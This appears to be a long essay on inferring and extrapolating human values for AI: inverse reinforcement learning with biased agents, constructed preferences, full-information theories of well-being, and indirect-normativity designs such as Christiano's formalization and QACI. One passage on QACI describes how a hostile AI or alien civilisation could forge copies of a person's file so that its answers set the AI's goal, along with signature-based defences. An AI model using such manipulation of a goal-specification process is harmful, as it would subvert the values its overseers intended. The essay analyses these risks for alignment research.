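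Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without the theorem. His "easy goal inference problem" is to find any reasonable approximation of what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. He considers the problem wide open and expects it to be very hard even for a person making simple decisions in a toy universe. Simple models of error work well enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city. If we ask instead what the human brain is optimising, he thinks the most likely principled answer is something like "reproductive success", which the person would not want an AI to maximise on their behalf.

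Yet people judge each other's mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. These "normative assumptions", as they call them, do not come from observation alone. Attempts to solve the problem differ mainly in which of these assumptions they use.

### Assuming biases, learning them, or asking the person

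One approach is to assume that people have particular biases. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) allow for biases such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and infer the biases and the preferences together.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give an example that shows why this can help. Suppose a reward that is t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its full value, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. Buying a gym membership costs Fred 1, exercising costs him 16, and the benefits afterwards are worth 30. When he is deciding whether to join, the whole plan is worth

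−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

so he joins. When the time comes to exercise, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so he goes home. A model that expects Fred to choose well apart from random slips might conclude that he enjoys owning gym memberships. A model with the right bias can work out that he values the benefits of exercise.

But it doesn't follow that Fred should exercise. His rewards stay the same throughout, and only his distance from them changes. Skalse and Abate describe a resolute person who sticks to the original plan, a naive one who joins and then goes home, and a sophisticated one who foresees this and never joins. An idealising transformation that makes Fred resolute by giving him more self-control favours the preferences he had when he joined over the ones he has when it is time to exercise.

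Assuming the wrong bias can distort estimates of a person's values. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), treating every person as rational apart from random slips distorted these estimates far more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person looks only a few steps ahead, so they take a nearby reward and miss a better one further away. A model that assumes they saw both infers that the distant reward can't be much better. Even a correctly identified bias may not affect everyone. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises earlier methods for giving less weight to every answer in a situation that tends to produce bias, including answers from people who avoided it.

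Researchers can also try to learn the biases from data. Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, using behaviour across similar tasks. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network was only an approximate planner, and its inaccuracy hurt performance much more than learning the bias helped. Adding more tasks doesn't get around the theorem, since Fred might be anti-rational in all of them, with every reward reversed. The method therefore needs a further assumption, such as that people are nearly rational or that we already know what they want in some of the tasks.

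Sometimes we already know a person's reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a server whose reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. Researchers who know this reward can infer the server's beliefs from their choices, provided they restrict what those beliefs could be. Without such restrictions, choices do not determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discounting all at once. It is hard to see which of Fred's deeper values we could treat as known.

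A further difficulty is that people are still learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches such a person. If the observer assumes only that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, they can do well in the long run by predicting that the person most wants whatever they did last. But under that assumption, no method is guaranteed to find out how much the person values everything else. We would often need to know this to extrapolate their preferences, for example when new information rules out Fred's favourite option and we have to find his second choice. An observer can recover these other values by making stronger assumptions about how the person learns and how their choices depend on what they have learned.

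Armstrong's own proposal, a 2019 research agenda, relies more on what the person thinks. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, it starts from "partial preferences", simple judgements that one thing is better than another, together with the mental model the person was using at the time. The agenda sorts these preferences by level and combines them from the top down. Fred's wish to be free of hatred is a preference about his own preferences, so it would come before his wish to kill Steve.

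The normative assumption here is that a person's views about their own desires should have authority over those desires. This leaves many of the judgements to Fred, which makes it more attractive than having a programmer list his biases. However, Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that people's assessments of their own values can depend on the order of the questions. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. We would still have to decide which of Fred's assessments to use.

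### What if the model of choice is slightly wrong?

Any practical model of how Fred chooses will contain errors, so we need to know whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that it may not. They compare reward functions by how they rank the possible ways of behaving, on a scale from 0 (the same ranking) to 1 (the opposite ranking), where 0.5 means the rankings are roughly unrelated. If the assumed discount rate differs at all from the true one, or the model is slightly wrong about which actions lead to which outcomes, we can't guarantee that the error in the inferred reward is below 0.5.

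Their explanation is that behaviour leaves some features of the reward undetermined, and these can matter when the discount rate changes. Suppose Fred values tomorrow's rewards at 0.9 of today's. He can have 1 today or wait for 2 tomorrow. Waiting is worth 1.8 to him, so he waits. He would also wait if waiting gave him −18 today and 22 tomorrow, because −18 + 0.9 × 22 is also 1.8. But if we use a discount factor of 0.85, waiting is worth 1.7 with the first set of rewards and only 0.7 with the second. We would then advise him to wait in the first case and take the 1 in the second, although we can't tell from his behaviour which case he is in.

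Extrapolation can cause this problem even when the model is right about Fred, because we may want to change how he discounts the future. Skalse and Abate, in their work on hyperbolic discounting, prove that in nearly all environments, even unlimited observations of a person who discounts in one way do not determine how that person would act with the same rewards but different discounting. So however long we observe Fred's impatient behaviour, it may not be enough to predict what he would choose if he were more patient.

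Some errors in a model of how people choose are harmless. If we assume that people choose better options more often, with some randomness, we can be completely wrong about how random their choices are and still rank Fred's options correctly.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too can construct a tiny error in the model that ruins the inferred reward, but only by altering the person's behaviour at exactly the points in the data, which they think is unlikely to happen in practice. They then assume, roughly, that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. Under the exact version of this assumption,

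expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of choice,

where c is a constant that depends on how sharply the person's choices reflect their rewards. Halving the model's error then halves the limit on the expected error in the reward. Their experiments, including one with real people playing a game of landing a spacecraft, also found that small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the reward.

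These results are compatible. Skalse and Abate look for worst-case guarantees, which a single contrived pair of reward functions can break. They suggest that ruling out such pairs in advance might help. Hong and colleagues assume the data point to only one reward function, so their result doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann. Together, the results suggest that better psychology would make inferred values more accurate once we have other grounds for excluding strange rewards. In their longer study *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate expect that nobody will fully eliminate either ambiguity or errors in the model, except possibly in very narrow domains.

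### Would it help to look inside the brain?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about behaviour, and two brains can behave identically but work differently. A faithful emulation of Fred would therefore contain evidence missing from his behaviour. If his brain compares the likely results of several actions before choosing one, indifferent Fred is a poor description of it. The emulation might also contain desires he never reveals.

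However, nothing in the brain is labelled as a value or a mistake. Suppose a circuit chooses whichever option produces the stronger signal. We can describe it as maximising the signal or as minimising the signal's negative, so the wiring alone can't rule out anti-rational Fred. And if one signal draws Fred to the sofa while another draws him to his running shoes, the wiring may show which signal determines his choice, but not whether that choice is a mistake.

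June Ku's MetaEthical.AI proposal describes how one might derive a person's values from their brain. Ku wrote an early version as computer code, but nobody could run it in practice because it assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. Whole brain emulations would probably also work as a starting point.

The procedure first assigns each brain a decision algorithm, which describes the brain in terms of beliefs and preferences instead of physical states. The best description matches the brain's causal structure, is coherent and concise, and makes the person's choices sensible ways of getting what they want.

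It then looks for the person's higher-order criteria, meaning their standards for what to value and how to decide. The procedure simulates many ways in which the brain might develop and combines the values of the resulting people. It gives more weight to those who better satisfy the original person's criteria and less to those whose values changed for unrelated reasons, such as noise, bias or mere association. Ku calls such changes distortions. Finally, it works out what the concepts in the person's values refer to in the world.

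Ku tries to stay neutral about people's higher-order criteria, but the procedure still depends on normative assumptions. It rules out anti-rational Fred by assuming that people's choices tend to serve their preferences. That assumption doesn't rule out rational Fred, who wants to do exactly what he does. To exclude him, the procedure has to rely on how well each model matches the brain's structure, and someone must decide how much weight to give that match relative to coherence and brevity.

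The procedure also assumes that higher-order criteria should correct ordinary desires, and that we can tell a proper correction from a distortion. Ku counts a change as a proper correction if the person's own criteria governed it. If a bias produced some of Fred's criteria, only his other criteria can expose it. Ku's proposal still rests on normative assumptions, but it makes them explicit enough for people to dispute.

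### Preferences people construct when asked

So far we have assumed that Fred has values for a model to recover, but on some questions he may have none until someone asks him. Slovic argued that people often construct a preference while answering a question. In his experiments with Sarah Lichtenstein, many people chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but then put a higher price on the bet with the large prize.

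Experiments on "choice blindness" support the same conclusion. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people photographs of two faces, asked which was more attractive, and then secretly swapped the photographs and handed them the one they had rejected. In most cases people didn't notice, and they often gave reasons for the choice they had not made.

Correcting a bias may not reveal a person's true preference, because they may not have one. For example, irrelevant digits might raise the price Fred will pay for a bottle of wine. If he has never thought about that wine before, he may have no true price for us to recover by subtracting the digits' effect, and any figure we get will depend on how we asked.

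Even a perfectly rational person can have gaps in their preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers someone who has to choose between options they find incomparable. They may choose one today and the other tomorrow, and a model that is built to assume a complete ranking will treat this as a reasoning error. We can test for a gap by making one option slightly better. Someone who valued the options equally should now reliably choose the improved one, but someone who found them incomparable may keep wavering.

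*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats rational choice as a social norm that people learn, and holds that preferences change with experience, social interaction and what people infer about themselves. The paper argues that this explains everything reward-based theories explain, with fewer assumptions. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result is a reason to be wary of choosing an account of someone's values because it is simpler.

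The experiments mostly used things that people had little reason to care about, such as unfamiliar bets and strangers' faces, so they don't show that people lack stable values. Park and colleagues' participants repeated most of their survey answers two weeks later, and Fred's wish not to be murdered surely doesn't depend on how we phrase the question. But extrapolation is most useful for unfamiliar questions, such as what the code of a friendly AI should look like, and those are the questions where people are most likely to construct their answers. We could put such questions to a simulated Fred in many wordings and orders, and treat an answer as his only if it stays the same.

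## Is there one answer to what a person would want if they knew more?

Suppose we had a perfect model of Fred and had agreed which of his habits are mistakes. If we specified every step of a simulation, including what Fred learns, in what order, and how long he then reflects, the model would give a definite result, or at least definite probabilities. But many different simulations fit the phrase "if he knew more", and if they produce Freds who want different things, we still have to decide which Fred's preferences to use.

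Philosophers have long argued about this problem, because full-information accounts define a person's good with the same kind of phrase.

### Asking the informed self about the actual one

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable times. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles. Brandt advises him to ask which job he would prefer after this therapy.

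What a person would want for themselves if they were fully informed can be useless to them as they are now. Muehlhauser and crazy88 give the example of someone who wants to see a film and needs to look up when it starts. A fully informed version of this person would already know the time, so they wouldn't want to look it up.

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton avoids this by asking what an idealised version of a person, A, would want to want if he were in A's place. This idealised version, A+, is A with complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and unlimited powers of thought and imagination.

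His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make him worse, and how little he would enjoy clear fluids. Given all this, Lonnie-Plus would want to want the clear fluids if he were Lonnie.

A simulation could do the same by informing the modelled Fred and then asking him what the actual Fred should seek. However, Railton admits that A+ may be unable to set aside his own new desires when he answers, much as a measuring instrument can disturb what it measures, and he thinks we need a "perturbation theory" to deal with this. Wali and Tayyab gave their personas articles about pasta and chess, which was a simple way to measure one such disturbance.

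Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that the informed self can't reasonably want Lonnie to have a desire that would be irrational for him, so it can base its advice only on information it could reliably convey to him. If we accept this, we have to discard any long-distance result that nobody could explain to the present Fred.

Railton holds that facts about Lonnie's body and situation make the fluids good for him, and that Lonnie-Plus's wish only reflects those facts. Others hold that the informed wish itself makes something good for a person. The LessWrong post *Against utilitarianism* quotes the philosopher David Enoch's objection to this second view. We keep a watch in working order because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If whatever it showed were the right time, we would have no such reason to fix it. Similarly, if Fred's wishes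 determine what is good for him, it is unclear why we should improve him before asking what he wants.

One answer is that people often have the wrong idea of what they are choosing. Sobel considers someone who has never tried pineapple but would love the taste. Their present indifference is little evidence of whether they would like it.

### The same facts in a different order

Velleman objected to Brandt that people can represent the same facts in different ways, with different effects on what they want. A table of road deaths and a film of one crash might support the same conclusion about a road, but the film will probably move Fred more. Asking for the most vivid presentation doesn't help much, since we could make the commuters' need for the road vivid too. We could show Fred every version, but the order in which he saw them might also affect what he wants.

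We can often say how one new fact would change someone's desires, as with Lonnie and the milk. To work out what a fully informed person would want, we might add such facts one at a time. Railton says this works if the order of the facts makes no difference to the final result, which he calls "a big 'if'".

Suppose Ann is deciding whether to support a new reservoir that would save farms from drought but flood a village. Her view has a score, which is positive if she supports the reservoir. If she has no view when she learns one of these facts, it moves her score three points towards the side it supports. Once she leans one way, she cares more about the people on that side, and a fact in favour of the other side moves her score only one point.

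| | After one fact | After both | After hearing both again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farms first | +3 | +3 − 1 = +2 | +2 + 3 − 1 = +4 |
| Village first | −3 | −3 + 1 = −2 | −2 − 3 + 1 = −4 |

Ann reaches opposite views from the same facts depending on the order she hears them in, and hearing the facts again makes her more certain of her view. A simulation that used only one order would produce a firm preference, with no sign that the other order would have reversed it. If it used both orders equally often, it would give a 50% chance that she supports the reservoir.

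If Ann were only estimating how many farms would survive, this would be a plain error, because Bayes' rule gives the same final probability whatever order the evidence arrives in. But the two Anns agree about the farms and the village, and differ only in how much they care about each. There is no equally accepted rule for how facts should change what someone cares about.

Philosophers have training in this sort of question, but the order of cases affects their judgements too. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) gave professional philosophers and other academics versions of the trolley problem, in which saving several people means letting or making one person die. Order influenced the philosophers substantially, and no less than it influenced the other academics. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or already had a stable opinion.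 Making people wait and consider other ways to describe the case didn't reduce it.

These were quick judgements about artificial cases, so they don't show that order effects would survive years of reflection. But they suggest we can't assume a simulated Ann will overcome these effects just because she is well informed and has time to think.

Railton gives another reason to hope for a single answer. People with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires, so a complete set of beliefs might determine a person's desires too. He calls this "another big 'if'". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is doubtful, arguing that if knowing some facts can't settle what to want for its own sake, we shouldn't expect knowing all of them to do so.

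A simulation can at least measure how much the order of the facts matters. Ten facts have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, but a random sample of a thousand would estimate the share of Anns who end up supporting the reservoir to within about three percentage points. A deliberative poll can't do this, because each participant can go through the event only once. However, random orders aren't neutral. Many would put exceptions before the basics, which a good teacher would avoid, so the results might mostly show what Ann thinks when she is confused.

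We also have to decide how to give someone a fact they would reject. A comment on *CEV*, a LessWrong post about coherence and extrapolation, gives the example of a modelled Christian fundamentalist who may shout at the AI if it tells him that God doesn't exist. The comment proposes instead to replace his expectations about what will happen with the AI's predictions, and then see what he chooses. This avoids the argument, but it also removes the part of him that would have objected.

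Asking the real person to imagine being wrong is less invasive. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, consider this only a partial improvement on asking what people want now, because the person's existing beliefs can still influence the answer.

The post raises the related question of whether to reconcile different people's values before or after extrapolating them. The same question applies to conflicting values within one person. If we settle the conflict between Fred's ambition and his love of leisure before informing him, he may interpret the facts differently than if we settle it afterwards.

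### Lives that a person has to live

Reading may not be enough to learn some of the relevant facts. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that becoming a parent can teach you what parenthood is like in a way that nothing else could, and can also change what you care about. You can't choose by comparing how life would feel with and without a child, because you don't yet know how being a parent would feel and your preferences may have changed by the time you find out. Paul suggests that you can instead choose according to whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become.

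We could try to get round this by having a simulated Ann live both lives and then report back. David Sobel considered this idea in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). If Ann lives the lives one after another and remembers them, the earlier ones will affect how she experiences the later ones. For example, once she has raised three children, she can't find out what it is like to grow old without ever having had any.

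Sobel therefore considers erasing Ann's memory after each life and restoring all the memories at the end. As Muehlhauser and crazy88 explain, he objects that suddenly remembering a life, along with many others, may be very different from living it, so Ann may still be unable to judge it. He also objects that the process might drive her insane. We could require that she stay sane, but then perhaps nobody who came through the process would be enough like Ann to speak for her.

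Rosati (1995) doubts that one mind could appreciate all the lives a person might lead. She says full-information accounts aim to lift us out of our limited perspective to a bird's-eye view. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) illustrates the difficulty with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity. Leading either life, unlike trying a flavour of ice cream, changes the capacities you would need to appreciate the other. An adviser who could fully appreciate both might be so adaptable that they had no character of their own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that this makes such an adviser hard to imagine, but doesn't show that one is impossible.

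It is also unclear whether living a life makes someone the best judge of it. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post by Muehlhauser and crazy88, points out that as a heroin addict they would think heroin was an excellent idea, but they wouldn't want an AI to treat this as a reason to give them heroin. The commenter suggests judging an accurate account of each possible life by the person's present values, which would make memory resets unnecessary.

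This approach works well for heroin, but it may be too conservative about parenthood. If Ann now puts little weight on raising children, she might dismiss the love she would feel for her own child just as she dismisses an addict's craving. Most parents would say they had learned something. To treat the two cases differently, we need some basis for calling one change an insight and the other a distortion, and Ann's present values may not provide it.

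*Against utilitarianism* suggests another reply to Sobel, which is to let the adviser make mistakes. Sobel's argument requires an adviser who never errs. If the adviser can err, imperfect memory resets might be good enough. The post cites Stephen Campbell, who would compare lives two at a time and accept a rough ranking, and Anton Tupa, who argues that someone can assess a life without adopting the viewpoint of the person living it. These replies suit extrapolated volition better than a definition of the good, because an AI needs only a reasonably accurate estimate.

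We could also give each life to a separate copy of Ann, so that no copy needs amnesia. Muehlhauser and crazy88 describe a "parliament", based on an idea of Nick Bostrom's, in which versions of a person vote and trade. The versions start from different points in the person's life and develop along different paths. The parliament also addresses another of Sobel's worries, that a person's ideal selves at different times may give conflicting advice, by giving us a way to combine that advice.

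However, no member has lived all the lives, so members may misjudge how their own life compares with the others. Muehlhauser and crazy88 add that if most of the possible lives drove the person mad and members were chosen at random, mad members could decide the vote.

Even if the members are sane, the result could depend on who gets the seats. Suppose every version of Ann comes to prefer the life she has led. Parenthood wins if 70 members are parents and 30 are childless, and loses if we reverse the numbers, so the result depends only on how we allocated the seats. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* discusses a more general form of this problem. If preferences determine which life is better, and each life comes with different preferences, we need another way to decide which preference counts.

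A comment on *Against utilitarianism* suggests that when some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the lives may be incomparable. On this view, disagreement in the parliament would correctly reflect that neither life is better for Ann, so it wouldn't mean that the simulation had failed.

### Why should the person listen?

The informed self might be so different from the actual person that the person has no reason to accept its advice. Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. In Norlin's example, a woman freely tells her friends their faults. Her informed self must have empathy to understand how this makes them feel, and so may want her to be kinder. But if she has no empathy, she may not care what an empathetic version of her would want.

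Loeb (1995) describes two intuitions behind full-information theories. One is that a person's good must depend on what could motivate them, and the other is that their motivations are better when they are fully informed. It may be difficult for these theories to respect both, because more information could improve a person's motivations while making those motivations less recognisably their own.

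Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's related point that the limitations idealisation removes help shape how we value things. Fred may enjoy detective novels because he doesn't know who did it. If he knew everything, he might have trouble remembering why that was fun.

Beaulieu (1997) replies to Rosati that a person's motivations can include ideals about what kind of person to be. If the blunt woman wishes she were more considerate, an empathetic adviser does represent something she cares about. This reply is close to Yudkowsky's clause about being "more the people we wished we were", but it doesn't help with someone who has no such wish.

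Norlin suggests a less ambitious kind of full information, in which the person knows everything they are capable of knowing. For a simulation, this would favour giving Fred more time with his existing brain. Arbital's later wording of extrapolated volition is much more demanding. It defines the term as what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it does and could consider all the arguments. No human brain could hold that much, so Fred would need a larger mind as well as a faster one.

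Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being's ideal world is full of elaborate patterns of light, produced by tiny machines for purposes it can't explain to him. It tells him that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether this being has seen something precious or has become an alien, and he questions whether there is a fact of the matter.

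If Fred were only made to think faster, he would be more likely to recognise his later self, but he might never notice that his reading order had determined his views. A more intelligent Fred might notice, but he would still have to decide whether to try to cancel the effect or accept it, as people accept that they would have loved a different home town if they had grown up there.

Sobel also worried that an ideal self might think the actual person better off dead. Having known a far better life, the ideal self might see the person's life as we would see our own after a severe brain injury. One commenter on Muehlhauser and crazy88's post attributes this to the human habit of judging outcomes as gains or losses from one's present position. They suggest converting such judgements into values for the outcomes themselves before extrapolating. Another commenter says the ideal self should advise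 improving the person's mind, since whoever made the ideal self has already shown how to do it. Muehlhauser and crazy88 think their parliament may not weaken Sobel's objection.

### Who chooses the procedure?

Carlsmith considers three ways to choose among idealisations. We could look for one that is best regardless of what the person thinks, use the person's actual views, or use the views they would have after being idealised. As we saw earlier, the first is difficult because facts don't determine how to weigh one value against another, and the second because Ann's present standards may conflict or be mistaken.

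Using Ann's idealised views to choose the procedure is circular, because we would already need a procedure to find out what those views are. Requiring only that she would endorse a procedure after going through it is far too weak a test, as Carlsmith points out, because someone who brainwashed her into valuing only paperclips could also make her grateful for the brainwashing. In the reservoir example, each of the two Anns would probably approve of the order that led to her view.

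Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical self has authority over you unless you give it that authority. You can be wrong about how to get something you already want, as Lonnie is about milk. Beyond such mistakes, he sees idealised selves as possible advisers, and thinks you choose how far to defer to them. A friend of his worried that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self, even if every idealisation procedure led to it.

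This is a problem for an AI that is supposed to discover what Ann would want. If part of the answer depends on a choice she hasn't made, even a perfect model of her won't contain that part. The model could predict which procedure she would choose if someone asked her today, but tomorrow she might choose another.

The best defence of extrapolation is to give up on a single ideal Ann. We could use her present standards to select a range of reasonable procedures, run them all, and count only the preferences on which they agree. This wouldn't settle whether to build the reservoir. But both Anns might want the villagers to receive new homes if it goes ahead, and the AI could treat that as part of her volition. Carlsmith allows for something similar. He thinks it would be a mistake for him to spend his resources on eating bricks, because hardly any of his possible idealised selves would want to.

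This defence is circular if we claim that Ann's standards select the right procedures because an ideal Ann would approve of those standards. We can avoid the circularity by starting from her standards because they are the only ones she has, but they might still be bad. For example, she might exclude every procedure that exposes her to criticism of her religion. The remaining procedures would then agree because they all leave out the same arguments.

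Ann could revise her standards in small steps, approving each change before it takes effect, an approach Yudkowsky allows for. This isn't circular either, since each step relies on standards she already has. But different sequences of steps could lead to different versions of Ann, so we would have to look for agreement across them too.

Carlsmith also asks why a person's views about procedures should outrank everything else they care about. Suppose Ann favours a procedure that makes her values consistent, then learns that it would remove her loyalty to an old friend. She might reasonably decide that the procedure is flawed. We should therefore show her the results of each procedure before she chooses one, although how we present them could influence her choice.

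Including too many procedures would be safer than including too few. If we count only unanimous preferences, adding a procedure can remove a preference but can never add one. With a wide range of procedures, the AI will therefore do less on Ann's behalf, but it will seldom act on a preference that came from one arbitrary choice of procedure. Unanimity may be too strict, since one strange procedure could rule out every preference, but any lower threshold is another choice for Ann to make.

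Different versions of Ann would probably agree most easily on what to avoid. Many would refuse to be poisoned, but far fewer would agree on whether she should have children or what she should devote her life to. On those questions, the AI may often have to report that her volition is undecided and leave the choice to the living Ann.

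## What could go wrong in a long simulated reflection?

We could choose the procedure ourselves instead of asking Ann to, write it down exactly, and leave the remaining philosophy to the person inside it. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) takes this approach. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for specifying an AI's goal by describing a process that would find the right values, instead of listing them.

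Christiano believed this was the first precise definition of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results. He did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI, and said you wouldn't want to run an AI with these values. But because the definition is precise, critics can say exactly where it might fail.

### One brain and centuries to think

The design starts with a mathematical definition of one person's brain, such as Fred's. We might record a huge amount of data from his brain and define "Fred" as the simplest program that reproduces the data. We then specify a simulated setting in which this Fred has an extremely powerful computer and can think for as long as he wants. He could study ethics, improve his own mind, or build other minds to help him. Whatever he finally writes down defines the AI's utility function, the rule for scoring what happens in the world.

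The AI doesn't have to run this simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of the design, compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)". Nobody could count those primes, but a standard theorem gives their approximate number, 2^(2^100) / (0.693 × 2^100). An AI might similarly work out that Fred would not want the solar system filled with paperclips without simulating any of his reflection. Christiano hoped that if people can reason about what the process would produce, an equally clever AI could too, perhaps by watching or asking them.

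One critic replied that we may as well solve the philosophical problems ourselves, instead of leaving them to imaginary people on imaginary computers. Christiano proposes delegating them because we face a threat of catastrophe, whereas the hypothetical Fred has plenty of time.

### A week at a time

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, is a later variant that replaces the centuries of reflection with many separate weeks. In Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, Fred's computer generates a random file of several gigabytes before anyone launches the AI, and Fred looks at it. In reality the file is gibberish and he does nothing more. If it had contained a question, he would have spent about a week on it and saved his answer in another file. QACI defines Fred's answer to any question as what he would have saved if the first file had contained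 that question.

A week is too short to work out what an AI should do, so Fred can pass his notes to another version of himself, who starts the same week with those notes as his question. This repeats until one of the Freds returns a finished formula for scoring the AI's possible actions. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano also considers scoring actions instead of outcomes, but is unsure whether this is a satisfactory alternative.

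*Implementing our considered judgment*, another of Christiano's designs, has a similar structure. Fred gets a few days to answer a question, and can ask an oracle for his own considered judgement about any other question, meaning what he would have concluded after a few days with the same oracle. To find out whether White can win a chess game, he could ask about each position White could reach in one move. The Freds who answer would do the same, until they reached positions where the game is over.

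An ordinary person may not be capable enough to start such a process. Christiano points out that a four-year-old's considered judgement about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction. He thinks adults may be capable enough, because they know to ask how to approach a question and can use the answer within a few days. If he is wrong, Fred's results might look as inadequate to a wiser person as the child's judgement does to us.

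### Finding the wrong Fred

In Christiano's design, the simplest program that fits the data might not be a model of Fred. As with the two models of Ann, a program could reproduce everything recorded so far but behave differently in the simulated setting. It might contain other intelligent beings who deliberately produce matching data so that their later output determines the AI's goal.

QACI doesn't require a definition of a brain. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, define a search through every universe that a computer could generate, using programs that extract Fred's random file from one of them. The definition strongly favours short programs, which have to find the file where it exists in the world, because a program that contained the file would be gigabytes long. Another program then replaces the file with a question and leaves everything else unchanged.

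The search could still find the wrong file. Leake hopes that accidental errors would mostly be harmless, because their scores would be random noise and the final score is an average over all the places found. Deliberate deception is harder to prevent, since a hostile AI or an alien civilisation could make copies of the file and attach its own answers. To guard against this, Leake and Persson use the answers closest in time to the question and require each answer to carry a signature that the AI doesn't have enough computing power to produce. Leake lists one danger as still unsolved. Someone might launch a hostile AI during one of the hypothetical weeks, and that AI could then write Fred's answer for him.

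The right person, once found, may also be a bad choice. According to *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change*, a post from Leake's organisation, QACI would produce an AI that maximises diamonds if the person wanted that.

### A mind outside familiar conditions

Even if we do find Fred, he then has to spend centuries in a place unlike anywhere he has lived. People often deteriorate in long isolation, and nobody has lived long enough to show what 300 years of thought does to a human mind.

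Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has criticised these designs since 2012, thinks the problem goes beyond loneliness. Dai notes in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* that machine-learning systems often fail on inputs that are unlike their training data or designed to fool them, and sees no reason to expect human values to be more reliable. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes Dai's comparison of a person to a badly designed AI that has passed tests only on "a very narrow distribution of inputs".

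Power is one of the unfamiliar inputs. Dai suggests that the young, idealistic Mao Zedong should not have trusted the man he would become, and that someone given "the keys to the universe" may have different values than they would in normal society. The simulated Fred is given that kind of power. Dai would therefore rather have an AI follow a well-designed social process than one person's reflection.

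However, Dai also thinks a simulated person could be safer than a real one, because we could give the simulated person a familiar, supportive environment with other people and keep out anyone who might manipulate them. Dai counts moral and philosophical reflection among people's built-in safety mechanisms.

Vladimir Slepnev, who has long debated these ideas with Dai, thinks reflection is dangerous and instinct is a check on it. He gives the example of someone whose theory of society implies that killing a whole class of people would bring a golden age, but who instinctively feels that killing so many people is wrong. If Fred spent centuries improving his theories, he might learn to dismiss that feeling. Dai hopes that people already have enough philosophical ability to solve any philosophical problem eventually, since they have made progress on questions far from everyday life.

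The design of the environment also affects Fred's values. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* asks whether the model should get hungry. Its author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out. But being able to suffer from hunger may be part of why people care about others. A programmer who omits hunger to simplify the model has therefore made an ethical choice, and centuries of reflection could magnify its effect.

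QACI has an advantage here, because each Fred lives through only one ordinary week with his usual friends and surroundings. But he has to rely on the earlier Freds' notes to learn everything they discovered. If their work would take years to understand, he must take most of it on trust.

### The arithmetic of drift

Suppose Fred cares about strangers, and this value has a 0.99 chance of surviving each simulated year, regardless of what has happened before. The chance that it survives *n* years is then 0.99^n, which is 0.37 after 100 years and 0.00004 after 1,000. For a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, the yearly risk of losing it would have to be about one in 9,500. Nobody knows the real risk, and observing people in ordinary life wouldn't tell us what it would be in the simulation.

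The risk may change over time. The table compares this calculation with three other invented cases in which the risk also starts at 1%. It shows the chance that Fred has a particular value at the end of each period.

| | 1 year | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% risk every year | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| Risk rises to 2% after 50 years | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.000000003 |
| Half of Fred's values are permanent, and half have a 2% risk | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
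| 1% risk, and a lost value has a 10% chance of returning each year | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

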